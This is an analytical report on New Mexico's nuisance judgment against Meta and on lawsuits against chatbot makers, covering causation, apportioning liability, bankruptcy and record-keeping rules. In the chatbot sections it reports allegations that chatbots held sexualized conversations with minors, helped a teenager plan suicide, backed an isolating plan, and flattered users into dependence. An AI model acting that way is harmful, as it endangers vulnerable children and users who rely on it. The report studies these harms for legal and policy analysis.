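Ward analyzed the 2023 New Mexico Youth Risk and Resiliency Survey, which covers middle and high school students. He adjusted for the confounding factors that the survey recorded and reviewed the medical literature, giving priority to studies with strong designs. He concluded that 1 in 10 children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern that would not have existed without social media. Those children made up 21% of all children with a concern.

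The two figures imply that about 48% (10% divided by 21%) of the state's children had at least one concern, so the category must be much broader than a psychiatric diagnosis. Ward also gave attributable fractions for particular problems, and the last column of the table converts each into a ratio, 1/(1 − fraction).

| Problem | Share due to social media | Actual rate compared with the rate without social media |
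|---|---|---|
| Symptoms of depression | 26% | 1.35 times |
| Symptoms of anxiety | 20% | 1.25 times |
| Less than eight hours' sleep | 15% | 1.18 times |
| At least one risk factor for suicide | 22% | 1.28 times |
| Disordered eating (middle school only) | 40% | 1.67 times |

The judgment does not include Ward's formula, his relative risks, his margins of error or a list of the factors he adjusted for. According to the judgment, high school students who used social media more than once an hour were 17% more likely to have symptoms of anxiety than those who used it less. With that comparison, the share of anxiety due to social media could not exceed 0.17/1.17, or 14.5%, even if every student used it that often, but Ward's figure was 20%. Unless the effect was much larger in middle school, he must have compared students with others who used little or no social media, or taken larger relative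 risks from other studies.

Biedscheid's conclusion was about a world without social media, so a comparison with non-users would fit it. But the Surgeon General's 2023 advisory, which he cited, put use among 13- to 17-year-olds at up to 95%. The few who use none probably differ from their classmates in other ways, such as having stricter parents, so an estimate based on them depends heavily on how well the researcher adjusts for those differences.

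On the simplest reading, the chance that social media caused a particular student's symptoms of depression is 26%, too low for her to win her own suit. The state's nuisance claim did not depend on any one student's case.

### Meta's attack on the figures

Justin McCrary, an economist at Columbia Law School, testified for Meta that Ward's findings were correlational and that he would give them no weight (Dinzeo and Swift, 2026, *Meta expert disputes New Mexico testimony on social media mental health causation*). A day earlier, a statistics expert for Meta had objected that the state's key witness ignored other explanations, such as wider access to mental health care (Salvatore, 2026, *Social Media Not Proven To Harm Mental Health, Judge Told*).

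Biedscheid addressed McCrary in one sentence, finding that McCrary's "own presentation of the data was incomplete" and that Ward's analysis was more thorough. He did not explain what was missing. He gave fuller reasons for rejecting three other Meta experts, who had testified that studies do not definitively establish that social media harms mental health. He thought they had applied too restrictive a test and should have considered the evidence as a whole. He also noted that none of the three regularly treats patients. That is a poor reason to discount testimony about statistics, and it would count equally against a computational scientist such as Ward.

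In July, the federal judge in the other states' case tentatively barred McCrary from testifying about causation there, according to MLex's *Meta loses bid to block US states' damages expert* (2026). His criticism of the survey is still right, because the survey questioned students only once and so cannot show whether unhappiness came before or after heavy use.

Suppose that half of the hourly users had been unhappy before they started using social media, compared with a quarter of the other students, and that earlier unhappiness triples the current risk of depression. Hourly users would then have symptoms 1.33 times as often as the others, even if social media had no effect. The actual ratio in New Mexico's high schools was 1.36. Ward's adjustments might have removed such a difference, but only if the survey had asked about students' earlier lives.

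McCrary went too far in giving the findings no weight, because the state's case did not rest on the survey alone. Ward had also drawn on outside research. Jean Twenge, an expert for the plaintiffs in the California cases as well, testified that most studies that follow people over time find that social media use leads to depression, and that people who cut back become less lonely and depressed. Other researchers interpret those studies differently, but the studies can at least address whether the social media use or the depression came first.

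The objection about access to care is weaker. Better access could increase diagnoses over the years, but Ward compared students within the same year, using a survey rather than clinic records.

Meta had a better argument about the size of the effect. If scores follow a bell curve and between a sixth and a third of students have symptoms of depression, Ward's attributable fraction of 26% implies that social media worsened the average student's mental health by 0.19 to 0.25 standard deviations. When Facebook reached American colleges, it worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, which would give an attributable fraction of about 10%. Today's platforms may well do more harm than early Facebook did, but a judge who accepts the 26% assumes they do more than twice as much.

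Even on Ward's figures, social media does not account for most of the rise in depression. If depressive episodes doubled in ten years and social media causes a quarter of today's cases, the rate would still have risen by about 50% without it.

Biedscheid wrote that even without the percentages, he would have found increased anxiety, depression and sleep loss to be the "highly probable result" of how Meta designed its platforms. An appeals court could therefore reject all of Ward's fractions and still uphold the finding that Meta created a nuisance.

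### From social media to Meta

Ward's fractions cover all social media, and some of Meta's rivals are more popular with teenagers. The judgment cites a 2024 Pew Research Center study that found 73% of American teenagers used YouTube daily and 57% used TikTok, compared with 50% for Instagram and 20% for Facebook. The state's own representative named Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube, X, Reddit and Discord as contributors to the harm. The representative also said that Snapchat is the main platform criminals use for sextortion, in which they threaten to publish a child's intimate pictures.

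The judge answered that the kind of use mattered as well as the amount. He asked whether a platform kept teenagers awake, worsened bullying or exposed them to predators. A middle school's assistant principal, the head of an arts school and a state education official had described Instagram as the main source of trouble in schools. Meta's 2022 research had found that 18.3% of teenagers on Instagram in a given week showed signs of problematic use. Twenge testified that Meta's platforms in particular were a substantial contributing factor.

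This evidence supports a finding that Instagram did some harm. It is much weaker evidence that Instagram did more harm than its rivals, because nobody had compared the platforms' effects on similar children. In Breathitt County, Kentucky, school staff had named YouTube and Snapchat rather than Instagram.

New Mexico law did not require such a comparison. Under the state's standard jury instruction, which Biedscheid used as a guide, a cause must be a "significant link" to the harm but need not be its only explanation. He also followed the California lead paint case, which held that a company's share of the harm is not a question of causation. Meta argued that poverty, abuse and other hardships also damage young people's mental health in New Mexico. Biedscheid agreed, but compared the state's teenagers to an injured person with an unusually thin skull, whom a defendant must compensate even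 if a healthier person would have suffered less. That rule makes Meta responsible for additional harm to vulnerable children without establishing how much of their distress is additional.

Biedscheid left out WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, because it does not recommend content or strangers to its users. A psychiatrist had testified that predators reach children through it, but Biedscheid concluded that the main danger came from the recommendations on Facebook and Instagram. He also thought the privacy that WhatsApp's encryption gives its users outweighed the risk. The distinction is sensible, though he based it on how the products work rather than on data about how WhatsApp's users fare. A company with several chatbots could make the same argument for excluding its homework helper.

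### An unexplained market share

The state's experts had proposed a 15-year program costing $3.7 billion. In its closing filing, the state asked for $953 million of that as Meta's "equitable share" (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG seeks nearly $1 billion payment from Meta*). That is about 26% of the program's cost. Meta's economics expert called the program "a spending plan" and testified that $27 million would be enough (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Expert Says $27M Is Better Number For Abatement*).

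Biedscheid started from the state's cost estimate, shortened the period to five years and reduced the amount further because other companies shared responsibility. Meta had not offered a way to divide the harm, but he thought the evidence and fairness required dividing it. He wrote that he had reduced the amount for most parts of the program to account for "Meta's market share". He gave no percentage and did not explain whether he had measured market share by users, minutes, revenue or something else.

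It is not possible to work backward to the number. The $567 million is 15.3% of $3.7 billion, and several combinations of period and share give that result:

| Part of the 15-year cost falling in the five years | Market share that gives $567 million |
|---|---|
| One third (even spending) | 46% |
| Half | 31% |
| 59% | 26% |

The judge also refused to award money for new clinics and hospitals. If he removed their cost from the total before applying the market share, the share must have been higher than the table suggests.

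The choice of measure could have changed the amount Meta owed by more than $100 million. The daily use figures that the judgment quotes for YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Facebook add up to 200 points, and Meta's platforms account for 70 of them, or 35%. With even spending, Meta would owe about $430 million at that share, compared with about $318 million at the state's 26%. Neither measure accounts for how harmful each platform is, although Biedscheid had just reasoned that Instagram's harm was out of proportion to its use.

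The order also costs Meta more per year than the state had requested. Spread evenly, the state's request of $953 million over 15 years is about $64 million a year, while the order's $567 million over five years is about $113 million. Heavy spending at the start of the program might explain the difference, but the judgment contains no yearly figures.

Ward's fractions seem to have played no part in setting the amount. According to Witness Directory's *Expert Witnesses Shape New Mexico's $953 Million Case Against Meta* (2026), Meta's lawyer suggested in cross-examination that the program would pay for every teenager's mental health care, whatever the cause. If he was right, the court should arguably have reduced the cost to the 21% of cases due to social media before calculating Meta's share. Assuming even spending and a 26% share, that would leave about $67 million. Biedscheid wrote that he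 was not making Meta cure harms unconnected to its platforms, but he described no such reduction.

The state could answer that a program has to reach every child because nobody knows which children make up the 21%. That is a good reason to screen every child, for which the judge set aside $90 million, but a weaker reason to charge Meta and its rivals for everyone's treatment, which accounts for $420 million of the fund.

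### Why five years

New Mexico's nuisance statute provides for abatement, not damages, so a court can order a company to address harm that exists now or is highly probable but cannot make it compensate for past harm. Meta compared itself to a factory that pollutes a lake. It argued that a court might order the factory to stop polluting but should not make it pay for every local cancer patient's treatment for the next 15 years. Biedscheid adopted the comparison and used part of it against Meta, treating the platforms as the factory, posts and advertisements as its product, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation as the pollution.

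He accepted that training more mental health workers would take years. But he concluded that a 15-year program would inevitably treat harms that do not exist yet, and that five years gave the state enough time to act. He did not explain in the judgment why he chose five years rather than three or eight.

He found no earlier New Mexico case in which a court created an abatement fund, so he relied on the California lead paint case and a 2025 federal appeals ruling about opioids in West Virginia. Meta had argued before the trial that state law allows no such award, according to MLex's *Meta says New Mexico's $3.7bn mental health remedy exceeds court's authority* (2026). IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital Superfund site* likens the order to paying for an environmental cleanup. The comparison is fair, but a cleanup usually removes a substance that inspectors can measure.

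### What the judge left to legislatures

Biedscheid found that autoplay, infinite scroll and personalized recommendations make it hard for teenagers to stop using the platforms. He nevertheless left all three in place, because restricting them would affect how Meta presents other people's posts, which could violate the First Amendment or Section 230. He also had power over only one company. If Instagram alone lost these features, teenagers could move to its rivals, and Meta would lose business and children would be no safer. He thought rules for a whole industry should come from legislatures or regulators.

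He gave similar reasons for refusing the state's strictest proposals on age checks. A federal law on children's data also limits what Meta may collect from users under 13. App stores and phone companies, which could help confirm ages, were not parties to the case. After the judgment, the New Mexico Department of Justice's briefing *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) recommended that legislators require age verification.

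The judge did order changes that he considered less closely tied to content. Meta must limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram, an average of three hours a day. The multistate settlement sets a stricter limit of two hours a day. Under the judge's order, Meta must also stop most notifications to users under 18 at night and during school hours, hide like counts unless a parent agrees to show them, and warn users about the platforms' risks.

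A nuisance order is supposed to end the nuisance, but this one requires Meta to pay for treating the harm while letting it keep some of the features that the judge held partly responsible. If the judge could have bound every platform, he might have ordered less treatment and more prevention.

The fund and the jury's penalty total $942 million, compared with Meta's profit of about $60 billion in 2025, according to WNYC's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*. The day after the ruling, News Radio 570 WWNC's *Meta Ordered To Pay $567M In NM Case* (2026) reported that Meta planned to appeal. In late November, New Mexico Courts' *High Profile Cases* listed no later decision in the case. If Meta appeals and posts a bond, the five-year period pauses until the appeal ends.

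### What a case against a chatbot maker would lack

Chatbots were a small part of the New Mexico case. An expert on child exploitation testified that users could draw Meta's chatbots into sexualized conversations, and Biedscheid ruled that Meta should have expected this. He ordered the company to prevent minors in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualized interactions with its chatbots. The state could obtain that order without showing that chatbots had weakened anyone's social skills.

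A state seeking money for weaker social skills would have to show that children's skills had weakened, and it would first need data like Ward's. He had a statewide survey that recorded both social media use and mental health in the same students. For chatbots, a state would need a survey that recorded how much children used each product and how well they handled conflict, along with earlier surveys for comparison.

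A chatbot case would also have less research to support it. When Meta challenged the survey, the state could point to years of studies and experiments on social media and mental health, and to two Surgeon General's advisories about social media and screens. Nothing comparable exists for chatbots and social skills, so a judge could not easily fall back on what was "highly probable" either.

Harm to the public would be harder to show in a case against a chatbot company. Biedscheid heard about emergency rooms where children slept in hallways while waiting for psychiatric beds, and about police overwhelmed by reports of exploitation. Pupils who walk out of group projects put some burden on schools, but the company would call that an ordinary part of teaching.

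The state would also need a better account of the company's share than this judgment gives. If a judge in the hypothetical state reduced the bill for the maker of product C to its "market share", the company could owe $4 million or $10 million, depending on whether the judge counted minutes alone or weighted them by risk.

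## Lawsuits against chatbot makers

No chatbot case has progressed as far as New Mexico's case against Meta. As of early December 2026, no court is known to have attributed a developmental harm to an AI product. Most lawsuits against chatbot makers concern deaths, violence and psychiatric crises, which lawyers can trace through recorded conversations.

### The families' lawsuits

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in a Florida federal court in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She also sued Google and Character.AI's two founders, who had returned to work at Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. She let Garcia argue that the app was a defective product, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's replies as speech protected by the First Amendment.

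That ruling only allowed the case to continue. Character.AI agreed in early 2026 to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). As a result, no jury decided whether the app had caused Setzer's death.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant and helped him plan his suicide. No verdict has been reported.

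Many similar suits are now part of Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431, in which one San Francisco judge manages cases from different California courts. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported about two dozen suits in July. The plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, and the litigation could last for years. By December 1 there were 33 suits, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Focal News, 2026).

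Adults are suing too. *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* (Redmond, 2026) describes a 49-year-old woman who blames long conversations with ChatGPT for severe psychiatric illness. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old boy and two over damage to mental health.

### The states' lawsuits

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT's safety. Quartz (2026) lists ten counts: four of deceptive or unfair trade practices, two of negligence, two of product liability, and one each of fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state is also suing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally.

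The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) seeks penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation and alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT. If a court counted one willful violation for each of 20,000 such children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million, regardless of how the product had affected them.

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that each state filed its own complaint, but the eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

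Oregon followed on November 17, suing OpenAI for $2.035 billion under the state's consumer protection law. Attorney General Dan Rayfield said that no specific incident in Oregon had prompted the suit, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). A deception claim does not require such an incident. OPB describes the money as damages, but the same sum would correspond to 81,400 violations at Oregon's maximum civil penalty of $25,000 per violation.

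All these state cases are at an early stage. Unlike the family suits in California, they have no single judge to manage them, so ten state courts could hear much the same evidence about ChatGPT and reach different conclusions.

### Acute and developmental harms in the complaints

The alleged harms differ greatly in how easily a plaintiff could prove their cause.

| Alleged harm | Examples | Main evidence offered |
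|---|---|---|
| Suicide or self-harm | Garcia, Raine, many coordinated cases | The person's own conversations |
| Violence against others | Florida and the eight states | Attackers' conversations |
| Delusions or psychiatric illness | Several adults' suits | Conversations and medical history |
| Bad medical or financial advice | Florida and the eight states | Examples and published tests |
| Dependence and isolation | Garcia, Florida, the eight states, Oregon | Families' accounts, published studies |
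| Weaker thinking skills | Florida and the eight states | Published studies |
| Weaker social skills | Florida | A psychologist's warning |

In the acute cases, plaintiffs usually describe dependence and isolation as steps toward a crisis. Garcia alleged in her complaint that her son withdrew to his bedroom and quit his school's basketball team in the months after he began using Character.AI. In a December 2024 suit against the same company, a Texas family alleged that their autistic 17-year-old had almost stopped talking, hid in his room and panicked when he tried to leave the house.

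Such changes come close to developmental harm. But each family described a sharp change in one child over months, and a jury could compare its timing with the dates of the child's chatbot conversations. If many children each lost a little social skill, a jury would have no sharp change to compare with those dates.

The states make broader claims. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight complaints cite ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of emotion as evidence that OpenAI tries to build dependency. Oregon's announcement similarly describes a design "hooking kids into emotional dependence" (Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*).

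### Florida's evidence on dependence and lost skills

As evidence of dependence, Florida's complaint cites a Drexel University study of teenagers' Reddit posts about their use of AI companions. The posts showed all six signs that researchers associate with behavioral addiction, including withdrawal and relapse, and some teenagers wrote that overuse had made them lose sleep or strained their relationships. The study cannot show how common these problems are, because teenagers who don't have them have little reason to post about their use.

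The complaint also cites the link between heavier use and loneliness in the trial by Fang and colleagues. OpenAI could answer that the participants were adults who chose how long to chat.

Another study tested chatbots, including ChatGPT, with invented teenagers in distress. In 90% of cases the chatbots supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month with no human contact. This is useful evidence of a design that could isolate children, and a lawyer could repeat the test on each company's product. But the 90% figure combines results from several chatbots, and no real teenager received the advice.

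The allegation closest to the hypothetical state's problem is that ChatGPT's design "damages adolescents' ability to develop normal human relationships". The complaint supports this with a warning from Anne Maheux, the psychologist whose phone studies measured children's chatbot use. She said a flattering chatbot may lead young people to expect friends, partners and parents never to disagree with them. This mechanism is plausible, but the complaint presents it as an established effect and cites no measurement of anyone's social skills.

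The complaint cites more research on thinking skills, much of it about adults. In an MIT study, people who wrote essays with ChatGPT showed weaker connections between brain regions than people who wrote without it, and 83% of the ChatGPT users could not recall a passage they had just written. The complaint calls this a physiological cost, but we would expect less brain activity while a program does part of the work. The study's main evidence that the effect lasted came from a final session of only 18 people, who switched methods.

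Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft asked office workers how much effort they put into thinking when they used AI. The complaint cites their study as finding that excessive AI use "leads to" weaker judgment, although it relied on the workers' own reports.

The complaint also cites a study in which students who researched a question with ChatGPT reasoned less well in their final recommendations than students who used a search engine, and a Brookings Institution report that warns of a cycle of dependence in which children stop thinking for themselves. Poor reasoning on one assignment is a reason to worry about ChatGPT in classrooms, but showing that students had lost ability would require evidence that they later did worse without it.

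None of these passages includes measurements of Florida's children. A complaint does not have to prove its case, and Florida can add data and expert testimony later. To show that ChatGPT had weakened a skill across the state, Florida would need something like the survey New Mexico used, with better evidence about whether ChatGPT use came before the decline.

Florida could win its deception claims with less evidence of harm. The complaint accuses OpenAI of hiding the risks of addiction and cognitive decline from consumers. A court could find that OpenAI misled parents about a real risk without deciding that any child had lost a skill. Such a ruling would not prove that ChatGPT harms children's minds, though news reports might describe it that way.

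### OpenAI's defenses

In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. The company argued that he had shown risk factors for self-harm, including suicidal thoughts, for years before he used the product. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help and that people around him had failed to respond to signs of his distress.

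Florida's complaint describes the same conversations differently, alleging that ChatGPT never refused to discuss suicide with Adam. Both descriptions could be true, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline and then continue the conversation. A jury can read the messages in order and decide whether the recommendations or the continued conversation mattered more.

The argument about earlier risk factors is essentially a but-for argument, which holds that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death if he would have died anyway. But California's substantial factor test allows for several causes. His history could also help his parents, since a company that knows some users are suicidal has more reason to design its product with them in mind. OpenAI could best use the history to show that his condition was already worsening before ChatGPT's replies changed.

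OpenAI also blamed Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT. Its terms barred minors from using the product without a parent's consent, and barred all users from evading its safeguards or using it for self-harm. In California, misuse defeats a product claim completely only if it was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. A company can easily foresee that teenagers will ignore its terms of service. A jury might still reduce the company's share of the responsibility if a user had worked hard to defeat a safeguard.

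In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known about the gunman's plan and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defense concerns what the company owed to strangers, so a court could accept it without deciding whether ChatGPT's answers contributed to the attack.

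In a case about social skills, OpenAI's strongest defense would probably be that the child had risk factors before using the chatbot. This is the confounding problem again, since lonely children may both use chatbots more and struggle more with friends. Misuse would be a weak defense, because a girl who tells a chatbot about a quarrel with her friend, and believes it when it takes her side, is using the product as its maker intended.

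### Who else may be responsible

The company whose name is on a chatbot may have made only some of the decisions that contributed to a harm. Another company may supply the model, an app store may set an age rating, and a parent or school may let a child use the product.

| Party | What it decides | Records that could show its part |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How agreeable the model is, what it refuses | Test results, dated versions, warnings to app companies |
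| App company | The character, memory, notifications and age checks | Its instructions to the model, dated design changes |
| App store | Age ratings and whether to offer the app | Information from the app company, complaints |
| Parent | Whether and how a child uses the app | Consent forms, account settings, alerts received |
| School | Which product pupils use, and for what | Contracts, settings, school account logs |

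Plaintiffs have already sued companies other than the one that runs the chatbot. Conway let Garcia pursue Google partly on the theory that it had supplied a component of Character.AI. The woman in Redmond's report sued Microsoft along with OpenAI, accusing both of rushing ChatGPT to market without adequate safeguards. Supplying a component and deciding to release a product early are different contributions, and a court would need different evidence for each.

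It also matters when a person used Character.AI. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), relying on 404 Media's account of a court filing, reports that to save money the company switched from developing its own models to adapting open-weight models, which other companies let anyone download. A teenager who used the app for several years might therefore have talked to models from different developers under the same character's name. The developer of an open-weight model usually cannot see how an app uses it or withdraw copies already downloaded. The developer would have a good argument that the app company was responsible for adding a romantic character, but that argument would be weaker if the developer's own tests had shown that the model encouraged dependence.

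In the earlier example, B's romantic persona accounts for 750 cases, or $7.5 million at $10,000 per case, but only because B runs on a model from A's company that rarely disagrees with users. If emails show that A's company had warned against romantic characters for minors, a court could reasonably hold B's company liable for the full $7.5 million. But if A's company made the model more flattering in an update and told nobody, A's company should pay part of the damages. The number of cases is the same in both situations, so epidemiology alone could not determine each company's share.

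An app store's responsibility may depend on what the app company told it. The eight states object to the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app. A store that relied on false information would be less to blame than one that kept a rating after many complaints.

OpenAI could argue that parents share responsibility, because it requires their consent for users aged 13 to 17. But Oregon alleges that the company often fails to confirm that a parent agreed, and that ChatGPT for Teens did not alert parents when children asked about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. A parent who linked the accounts, received warnings and did nothing had more control than one who never knew about the account and so had no real chance to supervise it. States also differ on whether a jury may assign a parent a share of the fault, and some limit children's claims against their own parents.

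A school district that sues a chatbot maker may have contributed to the harm it alleges. If the district required students to use the chatbot for homework and left its companion features on, it would have trouble holding the company responsible for all of the harm. A jury would need records of who chose those settings to assess the district's share, and a district seeking compensation has little reason to look for them.

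### When one company cannot pay

After a court divides responsibility, one of the companies may be unable to pay. Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Egypt Independent puts its assets at $50 million to $100 million, and Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million. According to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, Disney agreed to pay $20 million to license the company's intellectual property. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August, so Disney's payment would cover less than three months of losses at that rate.

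The company listed possible litigation costs among the reasons for its failure, but running its models was also expensive. It spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny. Bot Mutiny found nothing in the filings it reviewed about how the bankruptcy would treat the lawsuits.

A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against a company. Lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy are usually paid first. People with injury claims share what remains with other unsecured creditors, unless insurance covers their claims. If $20 million remained for $100 million of unsecured claims, each claimant would receive 20 cents for every dollar owed.

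In the hypothetical state, A and B each caused $15 million of the $40 million cost, and C caused $10 million. If C's company goes bankrupt and pays nothing, the state cannot recover that $10 million under several liability. Under joint and several liability, the state can collect the whole $40 million from either solvent company, which can then make the other contribute. Because A and B have equal shares, their companies split C's $10 million equally.

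| Situation | A pays | B pays | C pays | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three can pay | $15 million | $15 million | $10 million | $0 |
| Several liability, C pays nothing | $15 million | $15 million | $0 | $10 million |
| Several liability, C pays 20 cents on the dollar | $15 million | $15 million | $2 million | $8 million |
| Joint and several liability, C pays nothing | $20 million | $20 million | $0 | $0 |
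| Joint and several liability, C pays nothing and B can pay only $5 million | $35 million | $5 million | $0 | $0 |

In the last row, A's company pays more than twice its share because it is the only one with enough money. The company would object that C's risk per minute was four times A's and that it had no control over C. The state could answer that someone has to bear the loss and the public did nothing wrong. That answer is more persuasive if A's company supplied C's model or profited from C. In Garcia's case, a judgment making Google jointly liable could have protected her if Character.AI lacked the money to pay.

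Many states compromise between the two rules. Some impose joint liability only on a defendant whose share exceeds a threshold, often 50%. A and B have 37.5% each, so at that threshold neither would have to cover C's share. California generally makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses, such as treatment costs, but only severally liable for losses such as pain and suffering. Its courts have made an exception under which each company that supplied the same defective product can owe the whole amount. If a court treated a chatbot as a product, the exception could cover a model developer and the company that built an app on its model, but not three competitors.

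Several liability also weakens the incentive to make a small company's product safer. If C's company expects to have only $2 million when the claims arrive, a $10 million liability deters it little more than a $2 million one. Joint liability gives A's company a reason to care about C's safety, but A's company can act on this only if it has some influence over C, for example as its model supplier.

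Slow harms create a further difficulty, because a bankruptcy court normally sets a deadline for claims. A nine-year-old who talks to a chatbot today may not have noticeable trouble with friends until she is 13. By then the company may have distributed its money, and a buyer may own the app without its old debts. Companies that sold asbestos faced the same problem, and American bankruptcy law lets them set up trusts for people who fall ill later. That provision covers only asbestos. Without a diagnosis or a reliable estimate of future cases, a court would also struggle to decide how much money a similar chatbot trust should hold.

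Forty attorneys general filed a notice in Character.AI's bankruptcy case in October, raising concerns about the private conversations the company holds and its safeguards for children. They warned that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary restrictions on minors' access, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), and reserved the right to challenge any sale. Deleting the conversations would protect children's privacy but could destroy evidence that some of those children need for a later claim.

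## Rules and records that would make attribution easier or unnecessary

A legislature could decide in advance which records chatbot companies must keep and who may see them, so that a bankruptcy court doesn't have to choose between protecting children's privacy and preserving their evidence. It could also make an injured child's case easier to prove, or protect and compensate children without tracing anyone's harm to a company.

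### The minimum records

No real state could look up most of the figures in the hypothetical one. To estimate them, researchers would need at least these records:

| Question | Minimum record |
|---|---|
| Have pupils' social skills declined? | Teachers' ratings of a random sample every year, on the same scale, from before most pupils used chatbots |
| Can companion chatbots cause a decline? | Each child's date of first use, with ratings, loneliness and family circumstances from before that date |
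| How much of the decline do they cause? | Minutes a day on all chatbots and on social media |
| How much does each product cause? | Minutes a day on each product, the version and features in use, and the results of the company's own tests |
| Who should pay? | Dated records of who chose the model, character and settings, and what they knew about the risks |

A company could supply its usage figures as one line per child per day. Each line would contain a code instead of a name, the child's age band, the model version, the minutes of use, and whether features such as memory, notifications and a romantic character were on. At 200 bytes a line, a year of records for the 70,000 minors who use A would take up about 5 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a memory stick.

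These lines would not show whether a chatbot took a girl's side in her quarrels. Software could count such replies before the company deleted the text, but nobody could check the counts later unless some families let researchers keep full conversations.

Researchers also need working copies of old chatbots so that they can test the version a child used. Storage is cheap, since a model with a trillion parameters takes up only a terabyte or two. Keeping the model usable costs more, because engineers must also preserve the surrounding software and the company's instructions to the model, and guard it against theft. If a company rents its model from another company, only the model's owner can keep the copy.

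### Privacy

A log entry can expose a child even if it leaves out the text of the conversation. A bully, a blackmailer or a parent's divorce lawyer could use a record that a 13-year-old talked to a romantic character from midnight until 3 a.m.

Some legislators want companies to keep less user data. California's Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, began as SB 1119. The version analyzed in *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) would have required companies, by default, to delete a child's conversations and interaction logs within 48 hours. New York passed a law in October 2026 that makes companies check users' ages and then delete the age data, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that the penalties can include destroying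 data. A girl who sues at 16 over an app she used at 12 may therefore find no record of her use.

A company could delete what children write but keep the daily usage figures, and it would not have to share those figures widely. Sentinel, the US Food and Drug Administration's system for monitoring medicines, has insurers and hospitals run the agency's queries on their own records and send back summaries. Chatbot data would need one more step, because the company has the minutes of use and the school has the ratings. Both could send their figures to a statistics agency, using the same code for each child. The agency would match the figures, destroy the codes and let researchers take away only results for groups.

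The July 2026 version of the California bill would have given researchers anonymized, aggregated audit data. The data could show how long children use a product, but researchers could not match an individual child's usage time to her ratings.

A state could also keep records for a random tenth of accounts. That would expose fewer children's data and still show how minors divide their time among products, but a child outside the sample would have no company record to support a lawsuit. If families could opt out instead, the heaviest users might be the first to leave, and the remaining data would then understate use.

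Some risk remains, because a classmate who knows which week a boy was ill might recognize his pattern of use in the records. A law could at least set a date for deleting the records and forbid their use in a divorce or a school disciplinary case.

### Starting before the harm is visible

A study that begins after teachers complain has no earlier scores for comparison. The federal study of children who started kindergarten in 2023 already has such scores, so adding detailed questions about chatbots to it would be much cheaper than starting a new study.

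A new cohort would have to be large, because nobody knows in advance which children will choose which app. In the hypothetical state, 7.5% of minors use C. To detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between these children and others, researchers would need a random sample of about 16,600, including about 1,250 users of C. If half the families dropped out, the study would have to start with about 33,000, and adjusting for differences between the children would require even more. Large cohorts can also fail. The US National Children's Study was meant to follow 100,000 children from before birth to age 21, but the government closed it during its pilot phase in 2014, after spending more than $1 billion.

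Monitoring of medicines after release is a second model. Drug companies must report serious, unexpected side effects to the Food and Drug Administration within 15 days. Such reports work well for striking injuries that soon follow a dose. In 1999 a manufacturer withdrew a new rotavirus vaccine after reports of a rare bowel obstruction in vaccinated babies. Similar reports about AI products would work badly for harm to social skills, because parents are unlikely to report that a child has become slightly worse at compromise.

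Adam's Law has the same gap, since a company could probably comply without ever measuring whether children get on worse with their friends. The law requires a system for reporting incidents, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. It also requires companies to assess risks before they release a new or substantially modified chatbot, but Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, list only "severe" psychological harm among those risks. Drug regulators can order a manufacturer to run further studies after approval, and a state could similarly make chatbot companies pay for yearly ratings by teachers who do not know which children use which product.

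The Senate Committee on Appropriations expected that the state would also face significant one-time costs for writing the regulations and major annual costs for reporting on companies' audits (*SB 1119 (Padilla)*, 2026).

### The EU's new product liability rules

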